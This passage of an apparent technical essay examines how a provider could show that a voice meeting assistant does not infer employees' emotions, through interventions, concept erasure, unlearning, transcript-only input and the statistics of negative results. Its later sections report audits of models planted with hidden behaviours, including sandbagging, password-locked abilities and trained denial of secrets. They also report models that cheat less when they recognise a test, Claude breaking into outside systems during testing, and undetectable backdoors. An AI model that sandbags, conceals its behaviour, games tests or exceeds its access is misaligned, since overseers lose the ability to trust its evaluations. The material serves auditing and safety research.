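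*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the problem goes beyond dormant pathways. They trained an intervention that made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. With the gender of "woman" patched in, the model became more likely to continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". English has no such rule, and a competent model has no reason to represent one. The intervention had linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to another that changes the verb. Similarly, an optimised intervention could make irritation appear to control the minutes by linking a direction that separates sharp voices from calm ones to an unrelated direction that shortens summaries.

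Ablation can expose such a link. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found an intervention that seemed to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. When they removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about what one would expect if the model hardly used them. A provider accused of using inferences about irritation could run the same check. But the researchers mention another possible explanation for a small effect after ablation.

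### Effects that an intervention hides

When a tester removes one part of a model, other parts can make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this phenomenon, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows how to measure it with an example. Suppose an attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3.

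Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between texts, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that rescales the activations, which makes the remaining contributions relatively larger when one disappears. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

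In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that the parts of a model that oppose a signal are always active, and that ablation merely removes what they were opposing. They asked four models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They varied the strength of the signal from these neurons instead of only removing it, going from normal through neutral to the strength of the opposite verdict, and measured how 81 later parts of the models responded. For 68 of these, the response was close to a straight line, and 52 of the 68 worked against the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths also predicted those at two others well. If the opposition had switched on only when the signal disappeared, the response would have stayed flat and then jumped.

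If this holds more widely, it helps the provider, because the opposing parts also reduce the estimate's influence in normal use. A small change after ablation would then correctly show that the estimate matters little overall. However, the evidence comes from one kind of judgement and a sentence-completion task in GPT-2, and the opposing parts might not balance for particular recordings. A provider should therefore test several strengths within the natural range and check individual minutes as well as the average.

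A simpler problem is that the model may encode the same inference more than once. Suppose the assistant leaves out an objection if either of two separate encodings of irritation is strong. Ablating only one changes nothing because the other is still there, so the tester has to ablate both to see that the model uses the estimate. Editing every layer and token at once, as in the hiring study, catches copies that lie along directions the tester knows about, but misses copies in another form.

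### Maps that make any explanation fit

Testers could look for those other forms with non-linear tools, but such tools can find a pattern almost anywhere. In causal abstraction, the tester starts with a proposed account of how the model works, for example that it first estimates irritation and then decides whether to mention the objection. A program learns a map between the model's activations and the steps of that account. The tester uses the map to swap the value of one step between two runs, and counts how often the output changes as it should if the account is correct.

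*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an arbitrarily complex map can make any network fit any account that gives the right outputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that the activations retain all the information in the input. The researchers also reached 100% agreement on the task with Mary and John using language models whose parameters were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so the procedure that appeared to be in them came from the map.

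In the same study, the maps failed on names that had not appeared in training. As training progressed, the fit of linear maps also tracked the model's real ability more closely than that of complex maps, which fitted almost perfectly from the start. A tester should therefore use new speakers and repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random parameters. If the account fits the random copy equally well, its fit is not evidence about the trained model.

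Restricting the search to linear maps may also miss less than one might fear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model used a variable in non-linear form. But they had mostly searched with linear tools, so there is still reason to look for such cases. Linear maps also don't guarantee a sound result, since the failures in *Parasite Features* occurred with them.

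### Why use is easier to prove than non-use

A regulator needs only one well-tested case to refute the non-use claim. Suppose that patching calm scores into irritated recordings restores missing objections, that the effect appears with new speakers, and that random changes of the same size do not restore them. If the direction also comes from averages in separate recordings, a dormant pathway is unlikely to explain the result. The provider can suggest other possible errors, but each is specific enough to test.

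A provider who finds no effect has a harder task, because the non-use claim covers every way the estimate could matter. The direction may be incomplete, the model may rely on another encoding, or the effect may appear only under instructions that nobody tried. In the hiring study, race seemed to have little effect until the prompt described a real company. None of the intervention studies in this section used voices, so the provider of a meeting assistant would have to run its own tests on recordings.

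Combining interventions with paired recordings covers some of these gaps. Paired recordings detect an effect of tone however the model encodes the estimate, so they can catch the effects of encodings that the interventions missed. Interventions can reveal effects that cancel out in the paired recordings. For example, an estimate of irritation might make the model omit objections while a loud voice makes it include them, so the minutes for calm and irritated speakers would look equally complete on average.

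If both kinds of test find nothing, the provider can support a limited claim. For example, it could say that under its customers' usual instructions, changing the estimate of irritation across its natural range altered the share of objections in the minutes by less than one percentage point. That would be useful evidence about objections, but the model might still describe Ana less kindly.

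## Removing the inference and checking that it is gone

If tests show that Ana's irritation changes the minutes, or can't rule it out, the provider can alter the model so that it no longer forms or uses an estimate of her irritation, or it can keep her voice out of the model's input. Changing the input is much easier to verify.

### Training against an adversary

An early way to remove an attribute was adversarial training. While a network learns its task, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the first network's activations. Training rewards the first network for making the adversary fail.

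Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on a small network that predicted whether a tweet's emoji were positive or negative. They tried to remove information about the writer's race, which had been estimated from location and wording. Half the writers were in each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the network was trained without an adversary, a classifier recovered race from the activations with 64.5% accuracy. When it was trained with one, the adversary's accuracy was only 49.0%, so race seemed to be gone.

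The researchers then trained a fresh classifier on the finished network's activations. It had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, yet it reached 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, fresh classifiers also recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. Using larger adversaries or several at once removed more of the information, but nothing the researchers tried removed all of it.

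The network had apparently learned to defeat one particular adversary. A provider that removes information about irritation this way should therefore ignore that adversary's score and report how well newly trained classifiers detect irritation in new speakers.

### Making the averages equal

*LEACE* (2023) replaces this contest with a formula. It starts from an exact condition for when linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute:

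E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every value z

Here X is the list of activations, Z is the attribute and E means the average. For the meeting assistant, the average activations for irritated speech and for calm speech must both equal the overall average.

A linear classifier computes a score, w · X + b, so its average score for a group is w · E[X | Z = z] + b. If the groups' average activations are equal, their average scores are equal too, whatever the weights. *LEACE* proves that, in this case, no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, a family of error measures that includes the one used in logistic regression. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that if no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer, the groups' average activations must be equal.

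The method then finds the smallest edit, measured by average squared distance, that makes the averages equal. With two groups, it removes a single direction. In a test on short biographies, linear classifiers did no better than guessing at predicting the person's gender after the edit, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers. In the earlier example, two activations have the same sign when a speaker is irritated and opposite signs when the speaker is calm. If each combination of signs is equally common within its group, both groups average (0, 0). The condition then already holds and the formula would change nothing, but a small neural network could still tell the groups apart perfectly.

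This also happens with real data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to four image encoders' outputs for photographs of faces. The paper's scores measure ranking, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Classifier after erasure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to compute the edit | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

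The score of exactly 0.5 is mathematically guaranteed however much information remains, so a provider that reported only this score would give no evidence that the information was gone.

Erasure can also reduce performance on the task if the attribute often occurs with what the model needs to detect. A study by He and colleagues showed this with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771. When the researchers equalised the averages separately within each diagnosis, the task score recovered to 0.865 and the attacker's score did not rise.

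Irritation and objections are probably related in the same way, since people who object to a task often sound annoyed. If the provider equalises irritated and calm speech overall, it may make objections harder for the model to detect. The provider should instead equalise separately within speech that contains objections and speech that does not.

### Erasing non-linear traces

Researchers have also built erasers meant to stop every kind of classifier from recovering the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, showed that non-linear classifiers could still recover information about the attribute after earlier erasers of this kind were applied. Their method gradually reduces a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the activations and the attribute are independent.

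*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that preserved more of the useful information than Obliviator did. An encoder turns the activations into a new list of numbers that should be independent of the attribute. A decoder is then used to rebuild the original activations from this list and the attribute. If the rebuilt activations match the originals exactly, the list must contain all of their information except the attribute. For biographies processed by the language model BERT, gender classification accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance. Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator at the same level of erasure. With a small Llama model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but classifiers still identified gender about 63% of the time.

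The proof that this method works assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. Gender is plainly not independent of profession, and irritation is probably not independent of objections. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small departures from independence did little harm. But the erasure experiments used one list of numbers per text, whereas the meeting assistant computes activations at every layer and token.

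*LEACE* offers a linear procedure for removing a concept from a whole model. The procedure edits one layer at a time, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. In a test, the researchers removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun, from Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. If a model relies heavily on a concept, removing it makes the model's predictions much worse, even when the edit is precise. The researchers also conjecture that nobody can stop every non-linear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

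### Unlearning and relearning

Another approach, unlearning, trains the model further so that it loses one ability but keeps the others. The usual check is to retrain the model briefly and see how fast the ability returns.

Removed knowledge often returns quickly when a model is retrained on related material. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied several unlearning methods to a Llama model, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of the removed facts and tested it on the others. Much of the tested knowledge returned even though it was not in the retraining data, so the model must still have held it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also found that none of the methods it tested withstood 200 steps of retraining on related material.

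A removal can also look durable when the test uses too few retraining examples. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), the removed behaviour appeared in 2% to 3% of test answers after retraining on ten examples, but in 88% after 25. A model may also seem to resist retraining because it has lost its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after two unlearning methods, while other versions that seemed resistant had lost their general abilities. A provider should therefore also check that the model can still learn other things.

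Newer methods do better. In *RepSelect* (2026), the reduction that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method, and general exam scores changed by no more than one or two percentage points. But the study measured the reduction in the probability of each token in an answer, which on one dataset was 13%. Over 50 tokens, that leaves about 0.1% of the answer's original probability. A label such as "irritated" takes only a token or two, so the same reduction would leave most of its probability intact.

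How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that a provider who controls the parameters can reapply the removal with little compute after each round of fine-tuning. An employer who downloads the model can undo the removal and not reapply it. In either case, if fine-tuning on a few examples can undo the removal, the removal supports only the safeguard claim.

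Developers can get more durable results by leaving material out of the original training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation, and it scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

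Filtering is unlikely to work as well for emotions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not diffuse tendencies such as toxicity. People express anger in novels, emails and reviews, so filtering out all of it would remove much ordinary language. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a meeting assistant that processes audio receives the speaker's tone with every recording. None of these experiments tried to remove a model's ability to recognize emotion in voices.

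### Keeping the voice out of the model

The provider can instead put a separate speech recognition program in front of the model and pass on only the transcript. A result called the data-processing inequality then limits what the model can know. If the emotion affects the recording, the recording determines the transcript, and the transcript is all that the model receives, then:

I(emotion; activations) ≤ I(emotion; transcript)

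I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The activations therefore cannot contain more information about the speaker's emotion than the transcript does.

Suppose Ana says "Fine, I'll do it" once sharply and once calmly, and both recordings produce the same transcript. A model that receives only the transcript computes the same activations both times, so no classifier or decoder, linear or not, can tell from them which version she spoke. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Retraining the model on transcripts can't recover her tone either, because the transcripts don't contain it.

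If the transcripts differ slightly, the provider can calculate how accurately irritation can be inferred from them. Suppose it records 1,000 irritated and 1,000 calm versions of the same sentences, and the transcripts are identical except for the tag "[sighs]", which appears in 300 irritated versions and 100 calm ones. The best strategy is to guess "irritated" when the tag appears and "calm" otherwise, which is right for 300 + 900 = 1,200 of the 2,000 recordings, or 60%. If those rates hold generally, no analysis of the model's activations can do better than 60% on such recordings.

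The limit no longer holds if the model has a source of information about Ana's emotion besides the transcript, such as video or notes on how she sounded at earlier meetings. The inequality also limits only how much information about her emotion the model can get, not whether it guesses. The model may still decide from Ana's words that she is annoyed, and it may be wrong.

The speech recognition program receives Ana's voice, and its activations probably contain information about her tone, as Whisper's did. But that information can reach the minutes only through a transcript that anyone can read. To support the non-use claim, the provider can now compare the transcripts of sharp and calm recordings instead of searching millions of activations. If the transcripts match, her tone cannot have affected the minutes.

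A model that takes in sound directly has no such checkpoint, so the provider would again have to rely on erasure and probes. Koduru and colleagues found that the connector between the audio encoder and the language model changed how the activations encoded speaking style but did not remove the information.

### What a transcript still reveals

A transcript can still reveal emotion in several ways, which have different legal consequences under a ban limited to biometric data. The words themselves raise the least legal concern, because the Commission reads point (f) as allowing inferences from them.

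Tags are riskier because the program derives them from the sound of the voice. "[laughs]" by itself only records an expression, like the software that counts newsreaders' smiles. But if the model infers from "[sighs]" that Ana resents the task, the system as a whole has inferred her emotion from her voice. A regulator could reasonably argue that the sigh is still biometric data after it has been converted into text. A tag such as "[irritated]" would be worse, because the speech recognition program would already have made the inference.

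Timestamps raise the same problem because they can show that Ana hesitated, interrupted someone or spoke unusually fast. Punctuation may also reflect tone if the program writes "Fine!" for a sharp voice and "Fine." for a calm one. Transcription errors can also hint at a raised voice, which may be harder to transcribe.

The provider can delete the tags and timestamps and standardise the punctuation. It should then train the strongest text classifier it can to distinguish transcripts of sharp recordings from transcripts of calm recordings with identical words. If the classifier does better than guessing, the transcripts still contain information about how people spoke.

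A weak check could miss information that remains after removal. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) studied the reverse problem, removing speech from recordings while keeping household sounds. Afterwards, a speech detector detected speech in only 1.4% to 2.5% of the stretches that had contained it. But Whisper, a speech recognition model, still recovered 4.7% to 6.6% of the words, two to three times as many as it would by chance.

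Software that disguises voices may preserve emotion on purpose, so providers that want to keep the sound cannot assume that this software will hide how a speaker feels. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes a 2024 voice anonymisation competition that required entrants to preserve the speaker's emotional state, partly so that call centres could still have outside companies analyse the recordings.

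If a court extended point (f) to text, the provider would have to remove emotion from the words too. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested a similar step, rewriting prompts to leave out irrelevant mentions of the user's identity. It was difficult to completely eliminate the differences in answer quality that such mentions cause, because it is often unclear which mentions are relevant. "I'm fed up with always getting this job" would be hard to rewrite for the same reason. It expresses both a feeling and a complaint about how the team shares its work, and the complaint belongs in the minutes.

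### What the product loses

Removing tone makes some errors more likely. In a plain transcript, a sarcastic "Great, another deadline" can read as enthusiasm, and Ana's reluctant "Fine" can look like willing agreement. The transcript also lacks cues that deaf employees might want in captions. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) explains that software for detecting emotion or depression from speech relies on features such as pitch and rhythm. An assistant that receives only words lacks those features, so it could miss distress that a person would hear at once.

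Some laws require services to detect things related to the prohibited inferences. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. California has also required companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services since January 2026. Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to check that users are adults, and the regulator accepts estimating age from a person's face as one method. EU vehicle rules require new cars and lorries to warn drowsy drivers.

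These duties are mostly compatible with the bans, which the Commission reads as covering neither age nor tiredness. The New York law concerns what users express, which a chatbot can often detect from their words. A conflict is more likely at work, where an employee might sound desperate while saying that everything is fine. The medical and safety exception does not let an employer monitor voices for depression, so a workplace assistant may have to ignore a signal that a companion app could use.

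This is a reason not to remove the ability from a general model. A company that sells the same model in a companion app and a meeting assistant may want it to recognise distress in the app, but not to infer employees' emotions from their voices. The company can achieve both by giving the meeting assistant only transcripts.

### Removing a bias but keeping the knowledge

Making a model less aware of an attribute can increase bias. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), training a model to be harmless made it less likely to agree with openly racist statements. But when asked to match the words "black" and "white" with positive and negative terms, it linked "black" to the negative ones 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1% before training. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. The trained model seems to have treated the ambiguous words as colours, so its training against racism had little effect.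 When the prompts included names associated with race, trained models gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time.

Developers also need to read attributes to find hidden bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined how users' descriptions of themselves affected models' internal estimates of the users' expertise. Socio-economic status affected the models' answers, while race and gender affected only the internal estimates.

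Developers may be able to remove a harmful effect without removing the knowledge behind it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to match names with a gender or race, which requires knowledge about names, and to match professions with a gender or race, where any consistent preference is a stereotype. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that influenced the answers, then switched those features off. They measured bias by how far the model's answers for professions departed from equal shares for each group.

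Switching off features found in the gender-and-name task reduced the stereotypes about professions by 6.1%, and the model became 0.8% more accurate at recognising names. For race, the stereotypes fell by 34.2% and accuracy fell by 2.1%. So the model could lose some of its bias and still recognise the groups. But the improvement for gender was small, and racial bias worsened for some professions, including janitors and carpenters.

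The method also failed on a related task, matching professions with the education they require. It increased bias, measured against US employment statistics, by 75.5%, because the model began answering "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Choosing features by their correlation with the education labels reduced the bias by about 31%. A provider therefore can't assume that an edit that works for race will work for irritation. An edit that stops irritation from changing the minutes would support the non-use claim, but the model could still recognise irritation when a manager asks about it.

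## What a negative result is worth

Suppose the provider of the meeting assistant runs all these tests. Probes and decoders find no trace of a speaker's irritation while the model writes minutes, and the minutes don't differ between sharp and calm recordings. These results put an upper limit on how often the model makes the inference, though they don't prove that it never does. The limit depends on how many conversations the provider tested and how many inferences its methods would have missed.

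### From zero detections to an upper limit

The provider might check 3,000 conversations that represent normal use and detect no unasked inference in any of them. If the model makes the inference in a share p of conversations and the method always detects it, the chance of detecting none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

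For 3,000 conversations, the limit is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the provider would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one detection. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to about 0.15%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 conversations include employees with a strong foreign accent, the limit for those conversations is 2%, or 20 times the limit for the full set.

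*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical studies, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked before they reported zero events. The provider can test its own thoroughness by planting inferences in test copies of its model and counting how many its method finds. If the method finds 60%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.1% ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17%. For an assistant that handles ten million conversations a day, that is up to about 17,000 unasked inferences daily.

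The 60% is also uncertain. If it comes from finding 12 of 20 planted inferences, the true detection rate could be as low as 36%, and the limit would then be 0.28%. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the provider cuts 3,000 excerpts from 30 meetings and the inference depends mostly on who is speaking, the excerpts may provide little more information than 30 independent conversations, for which the limit is almost 10%.

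Making the conversations representative is hard. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* simulates a new model's release using real conversations with an earlier model, without identifying details. Outside evaluators generally can't do this, as OpenAI acknowledges, because companies usually cannot share private conversations with them.

A search can miss cases in records it doesn't cover, as Anthropic's search for security incidents did. The company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The scan had left out some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no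 others as severe.

With so many transcripts, the rule of three would give a tiny upper limit, so the detection rate matters much more. Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but a method that detects only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so an unknown fifth case might look quite different.

### Showing that a difference is small

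Paired recordings give the provider two rates to compare, and a negative result usually means "no statistically significant difference". A small test easily produces that result even when tone has a large effect. An equivalence test avoids this problem by requiring the provider to show that the difference is small. Before collecting data, the provider chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider negligible. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether the whole interval lies within the margin. Medicines regulators use this kind of test to decide whether a generic drug is absorbed like the original.

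The earlier invented example compared 2,000 pairs of neutral and irritated recordings, and the share of meeting minutes that mentioned an objection differed by 1 percentage point between the two. The table shows what the provider could conclude from the same difference in tests of other sizes, with a margin of 2 points.

| Pairs | Difference | 90% interval | Significant at 95%? | Within the margin? |
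|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 point | −3.7 to 5.7 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | No |
| 8,000 | 1.0 point | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 or 2,000 pairs, the provider has not shown whether irritation matters. With 8,000, it has shown that irritation changes the minutes, but by less than 2 points. The 8,000-pair result is the most useful of the three for the provider, even though it is the only one that establishes an effect.

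The provider still has to defend its margin, because point (f) does not set one. If employees raise 1,000 objections a month, a difference of 2 percentage points could mean 20 missing objections. A regulator could also argue that any real effect, however small, shows that the model used a prohibited inference.

### What was likely before the test

A regulator may also want to know how likely it is that the model makes the inference at all. That depends partly on how likely it was before the test. Take 100 models like the meeting assistant, and assume that 90 of them make the inference. If a method catches it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, it will flag 72 models and miss 18. It will also correctly clear the ten that don't make the inference. Of the 28 models with a negative result, 18 therefore make the inference, or about 64%. As a formula:

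(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.64

The result changes greatly with the starting probability and the detection rate:

| Detection rate | 90% likely beforehand | 50% likely beforehand | 10% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 29% | 4% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 2% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |

False alarms make a negative result less informative. If the method also flags 30% of the models that don't make the inference, the probability that a cleared model does make it rises from 64% to 72%, because the method clears fewer of the models that don't.

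It seems reasonable to start with a high probability that a model infers emotion from voices if it takes in sound directly, since researchers were able to read emotion or speaking style from the activations of Gemma, Inkling and Whisper. The starting probability is low for a model that receives only cleaned transcripts. The same negative result is therefore much more convincing for the second design.

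Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each catch the inference 80% of the time would together miss it only 4% of the time if their misses were independent. The 64% would then fall to 26%. But a probe and a decoder that read the same layer may both miss an estimate that the model stores elsewhere, in which case the second method adds little.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines evidence in a similar way to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive harmful tendencies that nobody has found. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges that each kind of evidence alone makes such tendencies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion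 depends on the four kinds not all failing for the same reason.

### Planting inferences on purpose

The detection rate in these calculations has to come from experiments with known answers. Laboratories check that a test can detect a substance by running it on positive controls, which are samples known to contain that substance. Planted inferences serve the same purpose for an audit method.

The provider could train some copies of its assistant to leave out objections when the speaker sounds irritated. It could train others to do something irrelevant, such as writing shorter minutes, and leave the rest unchanged. Auditors who don't know which copy is which would then examine all of them. The share of planted inferences they find is the detection rate, and the share of harmless copies they flag is the false alarm rate.

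In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built something close to an unasked inference into versions of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the models on 500 questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. They also trained the models to deny knowing the user's gender. Another model then used various tools to try to guess the gender.

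The best tools worked without access to activations. In one, the tester starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. In another, the model writes the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may have less effect. Tools that read activations also helped, but less.

This experiment was easier than a real audit. The guessing model knew that the secret was the user's gender and had to choose between only two options. The researchers had also planted a fixed belief about every user, whereas the meeting assistant would have to infer each speaker's mood from their voice.

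### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

In other audits, the investigators had to discover the models' hidden objectives. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams discovered this.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a much lower success rate. One team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to hide part of their ability. The team could also add harmless quirks, such as an overuse of double negatives, to mislead the auditors. Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. They missed one of the two locked models and wrongly identified all three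 of the others as hiding ability.

They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the full performance of both password-locked models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, making them look as if they had been hiding something. Taylor and colleagues warn that there were too few models to estimate a reliable detection rate.

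Sheshadri and colleagues automated the investigation so they could repeat it many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An investigator program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

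The program succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models. On the hardest type, however, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

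The detection rate therefore depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool found 87% of behaviours in models that had learned them from documents describing them and had received the weaker training against confessing. A provider that planted inferences only this way could report a high detection rate that would not apply to other models. If the true detection rate were 22%, zero detections in 3,000 conversations would give a limit of about 0.45% instead of 0.11%.

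The program sometimes failed even when its tools had found good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the program did not infer that the model was cheating on programming tests. A provider should therefore measure how often its auditors reach the right conclusion, as well as how often a tool produces a relevant clue.

### Whether planted inferences are a fair test

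Planted inferences may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that training on a narrow task changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues mixed their training data with ten times as much unrelated chat to make the secrets they planted less obvious. An estimate of Ana's mood that nobody planted would probably come from the model's main training on huge amounts of data, so its traces could be more diffuse.

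But planted behaviour can also be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to conceal it, whereas a model may infer Ana's mood without being trained to deny it. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to underperform don't need to plan to do so in their written reasoning, so auditors can't catch them by reading it. A model that reasons its way to underperforming might reveal this there, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

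Nobody yet knows which effect is larger for emotions inferred from voices. The provider should plant inferences of different strengths by several methods, and use the lowest detection rate in its calculations. It should also include natural cases whose cause is known, such as when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. If a detection method finds every planted inference but misses the natural ones, the planted inferences were too easy to detect.

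### Models that recognise a test

Relying on a negative result also means assuming that the model behaves in tests as it does in normal use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Models are getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

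Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum user peralice, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task measured the model's behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results tentative, but a tester who looked only at the 7% would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats on this task without the sentence.

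Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for the same effect in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic did not estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which readers need to know to correct the audit's results.

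The effect can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose did, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

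Thousands of recordings of actors repeating the same sentence in different tones would make it obvious that the meeting assistant was being tested. The provider should instead insert the paired sentences into long, ordinary meetings. AISI reports that realism helps. When it simulated a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, models considered much less often whether they were being tested.

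Test recognition probably matters less for probes on a separate audio encoder, because the prompt cannot affect that encoder. But the whole model writes the minutes, and it may write them more carefully when its input looks like a test.

AISI's reporting is a good example of how to qualify a negative result. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 never tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. But it added that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

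### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer can defeat testing more fundamentally by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a classifier's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about when such a backdoor is undetectable.

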